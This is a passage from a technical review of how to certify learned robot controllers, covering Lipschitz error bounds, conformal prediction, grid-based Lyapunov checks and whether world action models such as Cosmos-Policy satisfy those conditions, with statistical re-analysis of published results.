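*Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to decide where to sample. Its algorithm divides the region into cubes and splits a cube further when the bound there is too large, so it takes few samples where the MPC's action hardly changes. On the two-variable reactor of Hertneck and colleagues, with the same error budget of 0.0051, the algorithm used 1.56 million samples, about as many as the neural network's training set contained. Preparation took 10 hours instead of 500, and choosing an action took 0.044 ms instead of 3 ms, though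 on different hardware. At 90,000 test states, the largest error was 0.0025, about half the budget.

The bound needs the norm of the MPC's control law, which, like L_MPC, cannot be determined from a finite number of samples. Tokmak and colleagues compute the interpolant's norm on two grids and extrapolate to infinitely many samples, but they acknowledge that this may sometimes fail.

Corners in the controller's action make this problem worse. With the chosen kernel, every function of finite norm has a continuous derivative. An MPC's action usually has a corner where a limit becomes active, for example when the coolant flow reaches its maximum, which makes its norm infinite. The proof does not cover such a controller, even if the extrapolated norm works well in practice.

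Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025), in *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, need only a Lipschitz constant for the MPC, which can exist even if the control law has corners. They treat linear systems with bounded disturbances and approximate the MPC by a weighted sum of its actions at nearby grid points. The designer chooses the permitted error in advance, and the MPC treats it as part of the disturbance. Because the method needs a uniform grid, they limit it to at most five state variables.

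For larger systems they use neural networks, relying on a theorem that some network achieves any chosen error. In one version, each layer needs at least 3ⁿ⁺⁴ n neurons for n state variables. That is 26,244 for a system with four variables and about 5 billion for the seven-joint arm. Alsmeier and colleagues used 32 for a four-variable system. Ganguly and colleagues also found it difficult in practice to train a network to the permitted error.

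Kernels can also bound the error of a learned model inside the MPC, which is a prediction error rather than an imitation error. *Data-driven Kernel-based Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2026) requires this error to stay below a threshold in its stability proof. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) modifies the learning so that the error is zero at the target and grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. The MPC can then bring the system all the way to the target instead of only close to it.

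## What can be certified without a reference controller?

The tests so far have compared a network with an MPC that an engineer designed to be safe. A policy learned by trial and error, or from a person's demonstrations, usually has no such reference. We then have to build the certificate from the robot's equations, a learned model or recorded runs. Lipschitz constants let us extend what we checked at some states, or for one policy, to nearby states or policies.

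### Planning only where the model is accurate

A learned model g of the dynamics f is usually accurate near its training data and may be badly wrong elsewhere. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* bounds the error and lets the planner go only where the bound holds. Each training point is a pair of state and action. Let e be the largest model error at these points, and q their coverage radius in a region. The error anywhere in the region is then at most

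E = L_(f−g) q + e,

where L_(f−g) is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, which the paper estimates by the extreme-value method. In a one-dimensional example, the constant is 0.19, q is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so E is about 0.19.

Errors of this size could still compound over many steps. To prevent that, the controller measures the robot's actual state at every step and picks the action that the model predicts will lead exactly to the next planned state. Since the model is off by at most E, the robot lands within E of that state. Error from earlier steps doesn't carry over, so it doesn't grow by a factor of L_s at each step.

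Suppose the model is s′ = s + 0.1a, E is 0.02, and the plan goes from 1 to 1.1 with an action of 1. If the robot is actually at 1.02, an action of 0.8 makes the model predict 1.1, and the robot ends up between 1.08 and 1.12.

This correction requires at least as many action variables as state variables. An arm that accepts velocity commands meets this requirement because its state can be just its joint angles. The vertical drone doesn't, since it can't correct both height and speed in one step with thrust alone. For a given state, the model's prediction must also be a constant plus a factor times the action. The constant and the factor can both vary with the state, and two more Lipschitz constants, one for each, limit how much the correction can change the action. The planner leaves that much room within the action limits.

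If all three estimated constants are at least as large as the true ones, the robot stays within E of its plan in every run. The paper's target probability is 97.5% for each constant, which gives 0.975³, or about 93%, for all three.

Its larger simulated tests used a quadrotor and a seven-joint KUKA arm. The quadrotor model has six state variables, for position and orientation, and a separate action for each, whereas a real quadrotor has only four rotors. Training on nine million transitions gave a bound E of 0.134, and the largest error across 100 pairs of start and goal was about 0.01. A baseline planner that ignored the trusted region had an average maximum error of 10.6 and a worst error of 153. The baseline did better without feedback, with an average of 4.3, because the feedback corrections came from a model that was badly wrong outside the region. In tests with obstacles, none of the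 new method's 500 plans caused a collision, but a baseline plan did.

For the arm, 2,475 training transitions gave a bound of 0.111. The largest error in 25 runs was 0.038, compared with 1.27 for the baseline. In another task, the arm had to move from below a table to above it. It did so without a collision in all 20 plans, and the largest error was 0.107, just under that task's bound of 0.111. The baseline hit the table. The planner checked for collisions only at random arm positions near the plan, so even valid constants would not completely rule out a collision.

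The proof also has a gap. The planner only checks that pairs within E of the planned one lie in the trusted region. In the example above, the correction changed the action by 0.2, ten times E, so the corrected pair may lie outside that region. On the quadrotor, undoing a position error of 0.134 in one step would change the action by 1.34, while the training actions ranged from −1 to 1. The actual errors were small enough that changes of about 0.1 corrected them.

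### Prediction errors after a change of policy

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one, without a model of the dynamics. Suppose a self-driving car predicts a pedestrian's path, and we have recordings of 99 walks. For each walk, we note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions, and we take the 90th smallest of these as our radius. A new walk stays within this radius of its prediction with a probability of at least 90%, because its largest distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 walks.

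The argument requires the new walk to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If the car changes its policy, pedestrians may react differently, and the old recordings would then no longer represent them. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses Lipschitz constants to bound this shift.

Suppose the new policy's actions differ from the old one's by at most Δ at every step. Over T steps, the car's path then changes by at most AΔ, where

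A = L_a (1 + L_s + … + L_sᵀ⁻¹)

is the geometric sum from before. The pedestrian's next position depends on the current position, the car's state and the car's action, with Lipschitz constants M_y, M_s and M_a. For the same pedestrian with the same intentions, the path changes by at most βΔ, where

β = (M_s A + M_a)(1 + M_y + … + M_yᵀ⁻¹).

The distance we noted for each walk can therefore grow by at most βΔ, so adding βΔ to the radius restores the guarantee.

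There is a circularity, because the planner needs the radius to choose the new policy, and Δ depends on that policy. The paper assumes that the planned actions change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in radius. Let κ be β times that multiple. If κ is below 1 and recordings under the current policy give a radius c no larger than the radius R in use, the next policy can safely use

(c + κR)/(1 + κ).

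The first policy needs a radius that we already know to be safe. In a simulation with one quadcopter among five others, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 m. The recordings gave c = 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After a few more updates, the radius settled at about 1 m.

In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the corrected radius kept at least the required 90% of paths inside. With recalibration after each policy change but no correction, almost no paths stayed within the radius in the early updates, although the method recovered once the policy stopped changing much. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence for the correction, because no method caused a collision there. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

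The formula for β can be very loose. With the published equations for the pedestrian and a minimum distance of 0.8 from the car, β is about 190 over the 50 steps. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 would add 1.9 to the radius, which settled at 0.78 in the experiment. Without a minimum distance, there is no finite β, because the simulated pedestrian's direction of avoidance flips when the car passes through the pedestrian's position. The paper also allows β to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

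### Checking a function on a grid

Control engineers often prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step under the policy. If, for some level c, V falls at every state where V ≤ c except the target, a robot that starts among these states stays there and approaches the target. Safety can be proved with a barrier function, which is low at the starting states, high at the unsafe ones, and never crosses a threshold between them under the policy.

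We cannot check infinitely many states one by one, but we can check a grid. Let h(s) = V(f(s, π(s))) − V(s) be the change in V over one step, and let every state lie within q of a grid point sᵢ. Since h changes by at most L_h q on the way to the nearest grid point,

h(s) ≤ maxᵢ h(sᵢ) + L_h q.

V therefore falls everywhere if it falls by more than L_h q at every grid point. In the 1-norm, a valid constant is L_h = L_V L_f (1 + L_π) + L_V, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in state and action jointly.

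For the drone with speed feedback, each step multiplies the speed error by 0.8, and V is the size of that error. With grid points 0.01 m/s apart, q is 0.005. The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 4, so L_h is 6 and V must fall by more than L_h q = 0.03 at each grid point. V falls by 20% of the error, so the check succeeds for errors above 0.15 m/s. Using a single Lipschitz constant of 0.8 for the drone and controller together lowers L_h to 1.8, and the check then succeeds above 0.045 m/s. The check always fails very close to the target, because V cannot fall below zero, so a small region there needs a separate argument.

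*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) introduced this check for policies that a robot improves while it learns its own dynamics. It extends an earlier continuous-time method for fixed policies. The dynamics model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. The check uses the highest value of V that the uncertainty allows at the next step, so the certificate accounts for model error.

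Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the method had certified a much larger region than at the start, and the pendulum never fell. They used local Lipschitz constants for V, which kept the guarantee valid and made learning much faster. But they replaced the theoretical confidence factor with a fixed value of 2, so the stated confidence applies to each state separately, not to all of them at once as the theorem requires. They also acknowledge that the number of grid points grows too fast for large systems.

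In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) apply the check to systems with random disturbances. They train a network V that is at most 1 at the starting states, is at least 1/(1 − p) at unsafe states, and falls on average at each step until the robot reaches its target. The probability that the robot reaches the target without entering an unsafe state is then at least p.

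To certify p = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million. If the starting and unsafe states are 1 apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, so the grid would have to be extremely fine. Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds for the networks and refine the grid only where a failed check might succeed with smaller cells. With these changes, they certified probabilities up to 99.9999%. The Lipschitz bounds are still global, so one steep part of a network makes the check stricter everywhere.

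The check proves nothing if L_h is too small. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) computes a proven constant by dividing the region into boxes and rounding its calculations in the safe direction. Its grid examples have two state variables. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which studies railway power supplies, uses an estimate, which may be too small.

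If we check a learned model instead of the true dynamics, the margin also has to cover the model's error. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) bounds that error by its value at the nearest grid point plus (L_f + L_g) times the distance to that point. L_f + L_g is at least the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of f − g, but it can be far larger. If f and g both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and differ only by a fixed offset, L_f + L_g is 2, while the smallest valid constant of f − g is 0.

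### Following a whole set of states

Another approach starts with a box of states, given by an interval for each state variable. We compute a box that contains every action the policy can choose in those states, and then a box that contains every possible next state. Repeating this gives a box for each later step. Computer scientists call this abstract interpretation.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses abstract interpretation to train and certify policies under sensor errors. In its method, CAROL, the policy may receive a slightly wrong state at every step, and the certificate is a lower bound on the average total reward under the most harmful such errors. During training, CAROL penalizes the gap between the normal reward and this lower bound.

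In a small example from the paper, the next state is s + a plus noise that averages zero, the policy sets a equal to the measured state, and each measurement can be off by up to 0.5. Starting from s = 1, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Without noise, the next state then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and the second action between 1 and 3. If the reward at each step is s + a, the expected total reward over two steps is between 4 and 8.

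Boxes can grow even when the real errors shrink, for the same reason that interval arithmetic overestimated the range of v². With speed feedback, the drone's speed error after one step is s − 0.2s, so the error is multiplied by 0.8 each step while its box is multiplied by 1.2. Yang and colleagues use a tighter method, CROWN, for their final certificates, but the problem remains. They tested CAROL on four simulated walking robots with sensor errors of at most 1/255. The certified reward was already poor at a horizon of 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and 20 steps for HalfCheetah, while a full run lasts up to 1,000 steps.

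### Certifying the model or the robot

The boxes contain every state the model can reach, but the robot may reach a state outside them. Suppose a drone weighs 0.8 kg but its model assumes 1 kg. With 12 N of thrust from rest, the model predicts that the drone will be climbing at 0.11 m/s after one step, but it will actually be climbing at 0.26 m/s. A box from 0.10 to 0.12 m/s would contain the predicted speed but not the actual one. To certify the robot, we have to enlarge the box at every step by a bound on the model's error.

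CAROL certifies reward without a reference controller, using a bound that holds at each step with 90% probability in the experiments. By the paper's formula, the guaranteed probability that it holds for ten steps in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The theorem therefore subtracts a correction from the certified reward. This correction depends on the largest possible model error and on the Lipschitz constants of the policy, model and reward. The certified rewards in the experiments do not include it.

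The correction is also too small. In the proof, a state error grows by a factor of L_g L_π per step, which includes only the error's effect through the action. If the next state is s + a and the policy always chooses the same action, L_π is zero but an error in s persists. The factor L_g (1 + L_π), which corresponds to the one in the grid check, would be valid.

A model's error may also be measured on the wrong states. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) give an example in which the old policy almost never visits a region with negative rewards. A model that wrongly assigns a reward of 20 there has a tiny average error on the old policy's data, but the best policy according to the model leads to that region. Their method limits how much the probability of each action can change in one update.

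Other methods build the model's uncertainty into the sets from the start. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) computed regions that contain the true trajectory with high probability, and required each plan to end in a safe set. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart that balances a pole.

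*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler et al., 2025) keeps a set of all the dynamics consistent with the data so far. Every plan must be safe and return to a safe set under all of them. Among these plans, the robot chooses one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the candidate dynamics. It learns either from what it observes in that state or, if it ends up somewhere else, from the difference between the prediction and the outcome.

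Prajapat and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe with high probability and learns its dynamics to a chosen accuracy in finite time, without restarting. They demonstrate the method on car racing and on a drone with aerodynamic effects. The proof assumes Lipschitz dynamics and a known bound on a kernel norm of the dynamics. Finite data cannot supply that bound, just as it cannot supply a bound on the norm of an MPC in kernel interpolation. The theorem covers every candidate in the set, but the implementation relies on sampling.

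### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What we must know | Guarantee | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning with Learned Dynamics* | Lipschitz constants of the model and its error; as many actions as state variables | Worst case, if the constants are valid (about 93%) | Simulated arm with 7 joints |
| *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* | A safe first radius; how strongly others react to a change of actions | 90% of runs, with 95% confidence | Simulated quadcopter among 5 others |
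| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A Lyapunov function; Lipschitz constants; reliable model uncertainty | Worst case over a region, with high probability | Simulated pendulum |
| Yang and colleagues | A bound on the model's error | Average reward under the worst sensor errors, with high probability | Simulated four-legged robot, for fewer than 10 steps |
| Prajapat and colleagues | A bound on the norm of the dynamics; an initial safe set | All constraints at all times, with high probability | Race car and drone |

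All of these guarantees are probabilistic because the dynamics are at least partly unknown. If the equations are known and the constants are proved, the grid check gives a worst-case proof, but only for systems with few state variables.

The percentages in the table also mean different things. With conformal prediction, each run has up to a 10% chance of leaving the predicted region. The 93% for *Planning with Learned Dynamics* is the probability that the constants are valid. If they are, the bound holds in every run, but if one of them is too small, every run relies on that same incorrect constant.

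## Do robot models that predict both actions and futures meet the conditions?

Most of the controllers in the previous sections used a state of at most a few dozen numbers. A world action model takes recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "turn on the tap", and predicts both the coming images and the actions that go with them. To apply the one-step bound, we need limits on the action error ε and the realization error δ, and an action constant L_a that holds for errors up to ε. Tests of these models often instead measure how close the predicted images are to the real ones, or how consistent the predicted images and actions are with each other.

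### Two ways to predict an action and a future

*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A joint-prediction model, such as Cosmos-Policy, generates images and actions together. An inverse-dynamics model, such as LingBot-VA, first generates the images and then infers the actions that would produce them. Some models mix the two designs. For example, DreamZero learns to predict images and actions together but implicitly relies on inverse dynamics when it runs.

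In the inverse-dynamics design, each error term belongs to one part of the model. The image predictor can produce a future that no action reaches, and δ is the distance from that future to the nearest reachable one. The inverse model then picks an action, with error ε. An engineer can test the inverse model separately on real transitions with known actions, as long as only one action explains each transition.

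In the joint design, one network produces both the actions and the predicted future. If it had learned the distribution of real robot data exactly, every sampled pair would be physically possible, and with deterministic dynamics ε and δ would both be zero. But the design doesn't force the actions and the predicted future to agree. When an arm can pass an obstacle on either side, an imperfect model may combine images of the arm passing on the left with actions that take it to the right.

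The outcome alone isn't enough to distinguish the two errors. If a cup ends up 5 cm from its predicted position, the action may have been off by 5 cm (if L_a = 1), or the predicted position may have been 5 cm beyond the arm's reach.

These models also execute many actions between observations, which makes L_a larger. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested Cosmos 3 Edge, which outputs 32 actions at a time. If the drone executed 32 actions between observations, a constant thrust error of 1 N would change its final speed by 1.6 m/s, instead of 0.05 m/s for one action. The local radius r also shrinks, because the error must not add or remove a contact at any point in the sequence.

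### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Ruan and colleagues executed the predicted actions in simulation and compared the resulting images with the predicted ones. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, its latent code, and d is the mean squared difference between the two codes. The consistency score is exp(−0.1 d), so a perfect prediction scores 1. The score reflects the total error in the outcome and does not separate the part due to ε from the part due to δ.

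They ran Cosmos-Policy on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and LingBot-VA on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of about 50 simulated tasks for two arms. After scores were rescaled within each task, successful attempts scored higher than failures on average, by 0.76 standard deviations for Cosmos-Policy and 0.99 for LingBot-VA. The two sets of scores still overlap a lot. If both were normally distributed with equal spread, a random success would outscore a random failure about 70% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 76% for LingBot-VA.

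This probability is called the AUC, and a useless score has an AUC of 0.5. Ruan and colleagues report AUCs of 0.77 and 0.88, but only for tasks where successes had the higher average score. Leaving out the other tasks inflates the AUC. If a score is unrelated to success and each task has nine successes and one failure, which is about LingBot-VA's average over ten trials, the failure is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. In the tasks where it ranks in the lower half, it scores below seven of the nine successes on average, which gives an AUC of 0.78. The effect sizes of 0.76 and 0.99 are better evidence because they cover all tasks.

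On some tasks, such as turning on a tap, failures had higher scores than successes. In many of these failures the robot had stalled, and the model accurately predicted an almost unchanged scene. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. More generally, scores tended to be lower when the scene changed more, with correlations of −0.47 for Cosmos-Policy and −0.35 for LingBot-VA.

The error bound can hold even when background collapse occurs. If a model predicts that the robot will stand still, and it does, the state error is zero. The bound limits the distance to the predicted state, so it is useful only if that state is worth reaching.

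### Choosing among several predicted futures

Ruan and colleagues also used consistency to choose actions. At each decision, the model generates eight candidates, each with actions and a predicted future. In RoboCasa, they could execute every candidate from the same saved state and keep the one whose outcome best matched its prediction. A real robot can't return to a saved state to try each candidate, so their practical method averages the eight predicted futures and picks the candidate closest to the average.

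This consensus can be wrong, because all eight predictions come from the same model and may share a mistake. The average can also mislead. Suppose four predicted futures pass a pillar 1 m to the left of its centre, three pass 1 m to the right, and one runs straight into it. The average position is 12.5 cm left of the centre. If the latent codes behave like positions, the method picks the future that hits the pillar, because it is closest to that average.

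On RoboCasa, average success was 66.6% without consensus and 67.3% with it. On RoboTwin, it was 90.2% without consensus and 93.0% with it. A success rate p over n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 24 × 50 = 1,200 trials per method on RoboCasa, this is about 1.4 percentage points for each rate and 1.9 points for their difference, so the 0.7-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +4.5 points. Detecting a true gain of that size at two standard errors would take about 36,000 trials per method.

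On RoboTwin, with about 500 trials per method, the gain of 2.8 points is 1.6 standard errors. If the method had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. Both calculations treat the two methods' trials as independent. If the methods started from the same states, a paired comparison could be more precise.

The evidence against averaging actions is clearer. When Ruan and colleagues executed a weighted average of the eight candidates' actions, success on RoboTwin was 86.4%, 6.6 points (about 3.5 standard errors) below the result for choosing one candidate. The average of an action that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may hit the obstacle.

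### What internal agreement can show

Ahmed and colleagues check each candidate before the robot moves. Their selector, WISE, uses a separate inverse dynamics model to infer an action from the predicted images, then compares it with the world action model's proposed action. The total score also rewards smooth, valid actions and predicted progress on the task.

Write a_I for the inferred action and c for its distance from the proposed action â. By the triangle inequality,

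‖â − a\*‖ ≤ c + ‖a_I − a\*‖,

so the state error is at most L_a (c + ‖a_I − a\*‖) + δ, provided that the action error is within r. WISE measures c. It can't measure the other two errors because both depend on the true dynamics.

In the earlier example, the model uses a mass of 1 kg for a 0.8 kg drone, so it predicts a climb rate of 0.11 m/s instead of the actual 0.26 m/s. If the inverse model uses the same wrong mass, it infers exactly the proposed 12 N from the predicted climb, and c is zero. But the real drone would have needed only 9.6 N to climb at the predicted rate. The true action error is therefore 2.4 N, and multiplying it by the 0.8 kg drone's action constant of 0.0625 gives the whole state error of 0.15 m/s.

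Disagreement isn't proof of a bad action either, because different actions can have the same outcome, as with the two-rotor drone.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation, calling the match between the predicted and real outcome a "separate source of uncertainty". In one example, a banana stays near the gripper in the predicted images but moves away from it during execution. The inverse model infers how the robot moves, so the agreement can be perfect even if the prediction for the banana is wrong.

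The agreement score also averages over the whole chunk. If every continuous command is off by 3.2 standard deviations in one of 32 steps and correct in the others, the mean discrepancy is 0.1, and the score for continuous commands falls only from 1 to exp(−0.1), or 0.90.

Ahmed and colleagues tested WISE and consensus on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, using Cosmos 3 Edge on RoboLab and DreamZero on LIBERO. Both methods used four candidates per decision. The table compares the gains with those of Ruan and colleagues, using the standard error of the difference as before.

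| Tasks | Selector | Trials per method | Success without and with | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | Consensus | 1,200 | 66.6%, 67.3% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| RoboTwin | Consensus | about 500 | 90.2%, 93.0% | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| LIBERO | Consensus | 2,000 | 75.1%, 75.9% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| RoboLab | Consensus | 50 | 6%, 18% | 12 | 6.4 |
| LIBERO | WISE | 2,000 | 75.1%, 78.3% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
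| RoboLab | WISE | 50 | 6%, 24% | 18 | 6.9 |

WISE's gains are more than two standard errors on both sets of tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from agreement between action and future. On RoboLab, the base model succeeded in 3 of 50 episodes, selection by agreement alone in 8, selection by predicted progress alone in 10, and WISE in 12. Removing the agreement score would have changed 17% of WISE's choices on RoboLab and 30% on LIBERO, while removing the progress score would have changed almost half on each.

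### Direct measurements of action error

In *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately an inverse model recovers actions. The model is a small network inside a planner that predicts latent codes, not a full world action model. It is given two codes five or ten steps apart and has to infer the first action taken between them.

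They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average action and negative for anything worse. R² was negative in all four simulated environments at both gaps. At the five-step gap, it ranged from −0.02 in TwoRoom, where a dot has to pass through a doorway, to −13.4 in Push-T, which means a mean squared error about 14 times that of always guessing the average action.

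This is weak evidence about world action models, which can infer actions from images much closer together in time. Jiang and colleagues trained their network only on gaps of up to three steps and don't report its accuracy for a single step. Over longer gaps, many different first actions can lead to the same state, so even a good network could not identify the one taken.

The inferred actions were still useful as a starting point for a search, raising average success by 27 points when goals were distant and the search budget was small. An estimate can evidently help a search even when it is far too inaccurate for an error bound.

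In the simulator replays described earlier, *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* found actions with a lower prediction error than the recorded action but a worse physical outcome. It changed recorded actions slightly in the direction that lowers the model's prediction error fastest. In each of four environments, it executed 1,000 of these changed actions for each model and size of change. The average distance between their outcomes and the recorded ones grew with the size of the change.

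An imperfect model usually has such actions. Suppose a model of the drone predicts speeds that are 0.01 m/s too low but has the correct slope of 0.05. To reach 0.11 m/s, a planner using this model chooses 12.2 N instead of 12 N, and the drone ends up 0.01 m/s too fast. If the model has the same error at 12 N but a slope of only 0.005, the planner chooses 14 N, and the drone ends up 0.1 m/s too fast. Both models have the same prediction error at the correct action, but the one whose predictions change too little with thrust causes ten times the state error.

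The paper's remedy is to penalize the model during training when altered actions have lower prediction errors on average than the recorded ones. In a strict version of TwoRoom, this raised one model's success rate from 82.0% to 95.8%. The paper's tests cover simulated tasks and models that predict latent codes, not full world action models.

### Making the action and the future agree

A policy that chooses an action from a predicted future needs that prediction first, but a dynamics model can't make the prediction without the action. Lee, Lee and colleagues resolve this in *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* by generating the action and the future together. A policy network and a dynamics network each start from random noise and refine their outputs over K steps. At every step, each network receives the other's latest estimate.

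Let τ run from 0 at the start of this process to 1 at the end. L_π is a Lipschitz constant for how the policy network's output depends on the predicted future, and L_f is one for how the dynamics network's output depends on the action. Each network estimates its final result by extending its current output over the remaining time, 1 − τ. A change in the future therefore changes the action estimate by at most (1 − τ) L_π times as much. That change in turn affects the next estimate of the future by at most a factor of (1 − τ) L_f. A full round trip multiplies a disagreement by at most

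(1 − τ)² L_π L_f.

If L_π L_f is below 1, the two networks agree on exactly one pair of action and future at each τ, and repeated exchanges converge to it.

Both constants describe the networks, not the environment. Lee and colleagues estimated them by sampling on four simulated tasks and found round-trip factors between 0.055 and 0.419 at τ = 0. These estimates may be too low because they are averages over 200 states, with only eight random directions sampled at each state. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length along the steepest direction.

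The paper also bounds the distance from the generated action â and future ô to an expert's action a_exp and the future o_exp that followed it. If we treat the images as states, o_exp = f(s, a_exp), and the usual detour gives

‖f(s, â) − ô‖ ≤ L_a ‖â − a_exp‖ + ‖o_exp − ô‖.

The theorem would then supply bounds that can serve as ε and δ, and we would need only the environment's L_a and r. But its bound on the action error depends on the networks' largest errors, which it assumes are bounded. Its bound on the error in the generated future shrinks like 1/K, but one assumption already requires that future to be within a distance proportional to 1/K of its correct value. The theorem also allows only one expert action for each pair of current and future images.

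The exchange worked well for choosing actions. With 100 demonstrations per task, average success in simulation was 68.8%, compared with 43.9% for the best alternative. Removing the dynamics network lowered success at drawing a triangle from 55.7% to 22.3%.

The search system World Action Planner predicts a future for each action it considers, so it needs no inverse model. The state error is the prediction error for the executed action. Zhang and colleagues' analysis splits the loss in value from one decision into parts due to the coarseness of the search, the error in the initial guess that the search can't correct, and the errors of the learned components. They define but do not bound the component errors, and they state that the result is not a performance guarantee.

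The analysis also assumes that a small error in a predicted trajectory has only a small effect on the planner's choice. Zhang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail first. A video model can be accurate almost everywhere and still hallucinate a single contact, and "one contact event is enough to reverse a comparison". If a gripper would miss a block by 1 mm and the model's prediction is off by 2 mm, the predicted video can show a successful grasp. The planner may then choose that action over one that would have worked.

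Predicted futures can be useful despite such errors. On two new tasks with a real robot arm, World Action Planner succeeded in 26 of 40 trials, while the same system without predicted futures succeeded in 4.

### From image distance to state distance

A limit on the distance between images does not limit the state error. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and shows a cup that covers 400 pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the table. If the predicted and actual positions of the cup don't overlap, 800 pixels differ by 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.004, whether the positions are 10 cm or 80 cm apart. Brightening the whole image by 0.07 gives a larger error, 0.0049, although nothing has moved. A single image also doesn't show the cup's speed.

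Ruan and colleagues compare latent codes because these are less sensitive to small pixel changes. To convert a latent distance into a state distance, though, we need a lower Lipschitz bound for the encoder E, a number m > 0 such that

‖E(s₁) − E(s₂)‖ ≥ m ‖s₁ − s₂‖,

where E(s) is the code of the image taken in state s. The state error is then at most the latent distance divided by m. If two different states produce the same image, for example because the gripper hides the cup, no such m exists.

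A simulator can avoid this problem because it records the physical state, so we can measure errors in object positions, joint angles and speeds directly. We can also restore a saved state and search for the action whose outcome comes closest to the predicted state. The distance between that outcome and the predicted state is an upper estimate of δ, and the distance between that action and the executed one is an estimate of ε.

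We can then measure slopes by making small changes to the action, which may also reveal jumps. The largest slope is a lower estimate of L_a, and the distance to the nearest jump we find is an upper estimate of r. Both estimates err on the unsafe side, so a proof would still need knowledge of the physics.

If we only need to know how far outcomes stray from predictions, conformal prediction gives a statistical bound without L_a. If we had the largest physical error from each of the 1,200 RoboCasa trials, the 1,081st smallest would be a radius that holds for about 90% of new trials with the same mix of tasks and starting states. We would need the largest error in each trial because an average over the episode, like the one in the consistency analysis, can be small even if the model fails to predict a dropped cup, as long as most of its other predictions are accurate.

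The trials would also have to use the final method for choosing among candidates, since choosing differently leads to different states and errors. For a robot in a real kitchen, the recordings would have to come from real kitchens, with sensors that track the objects as well as the arm.
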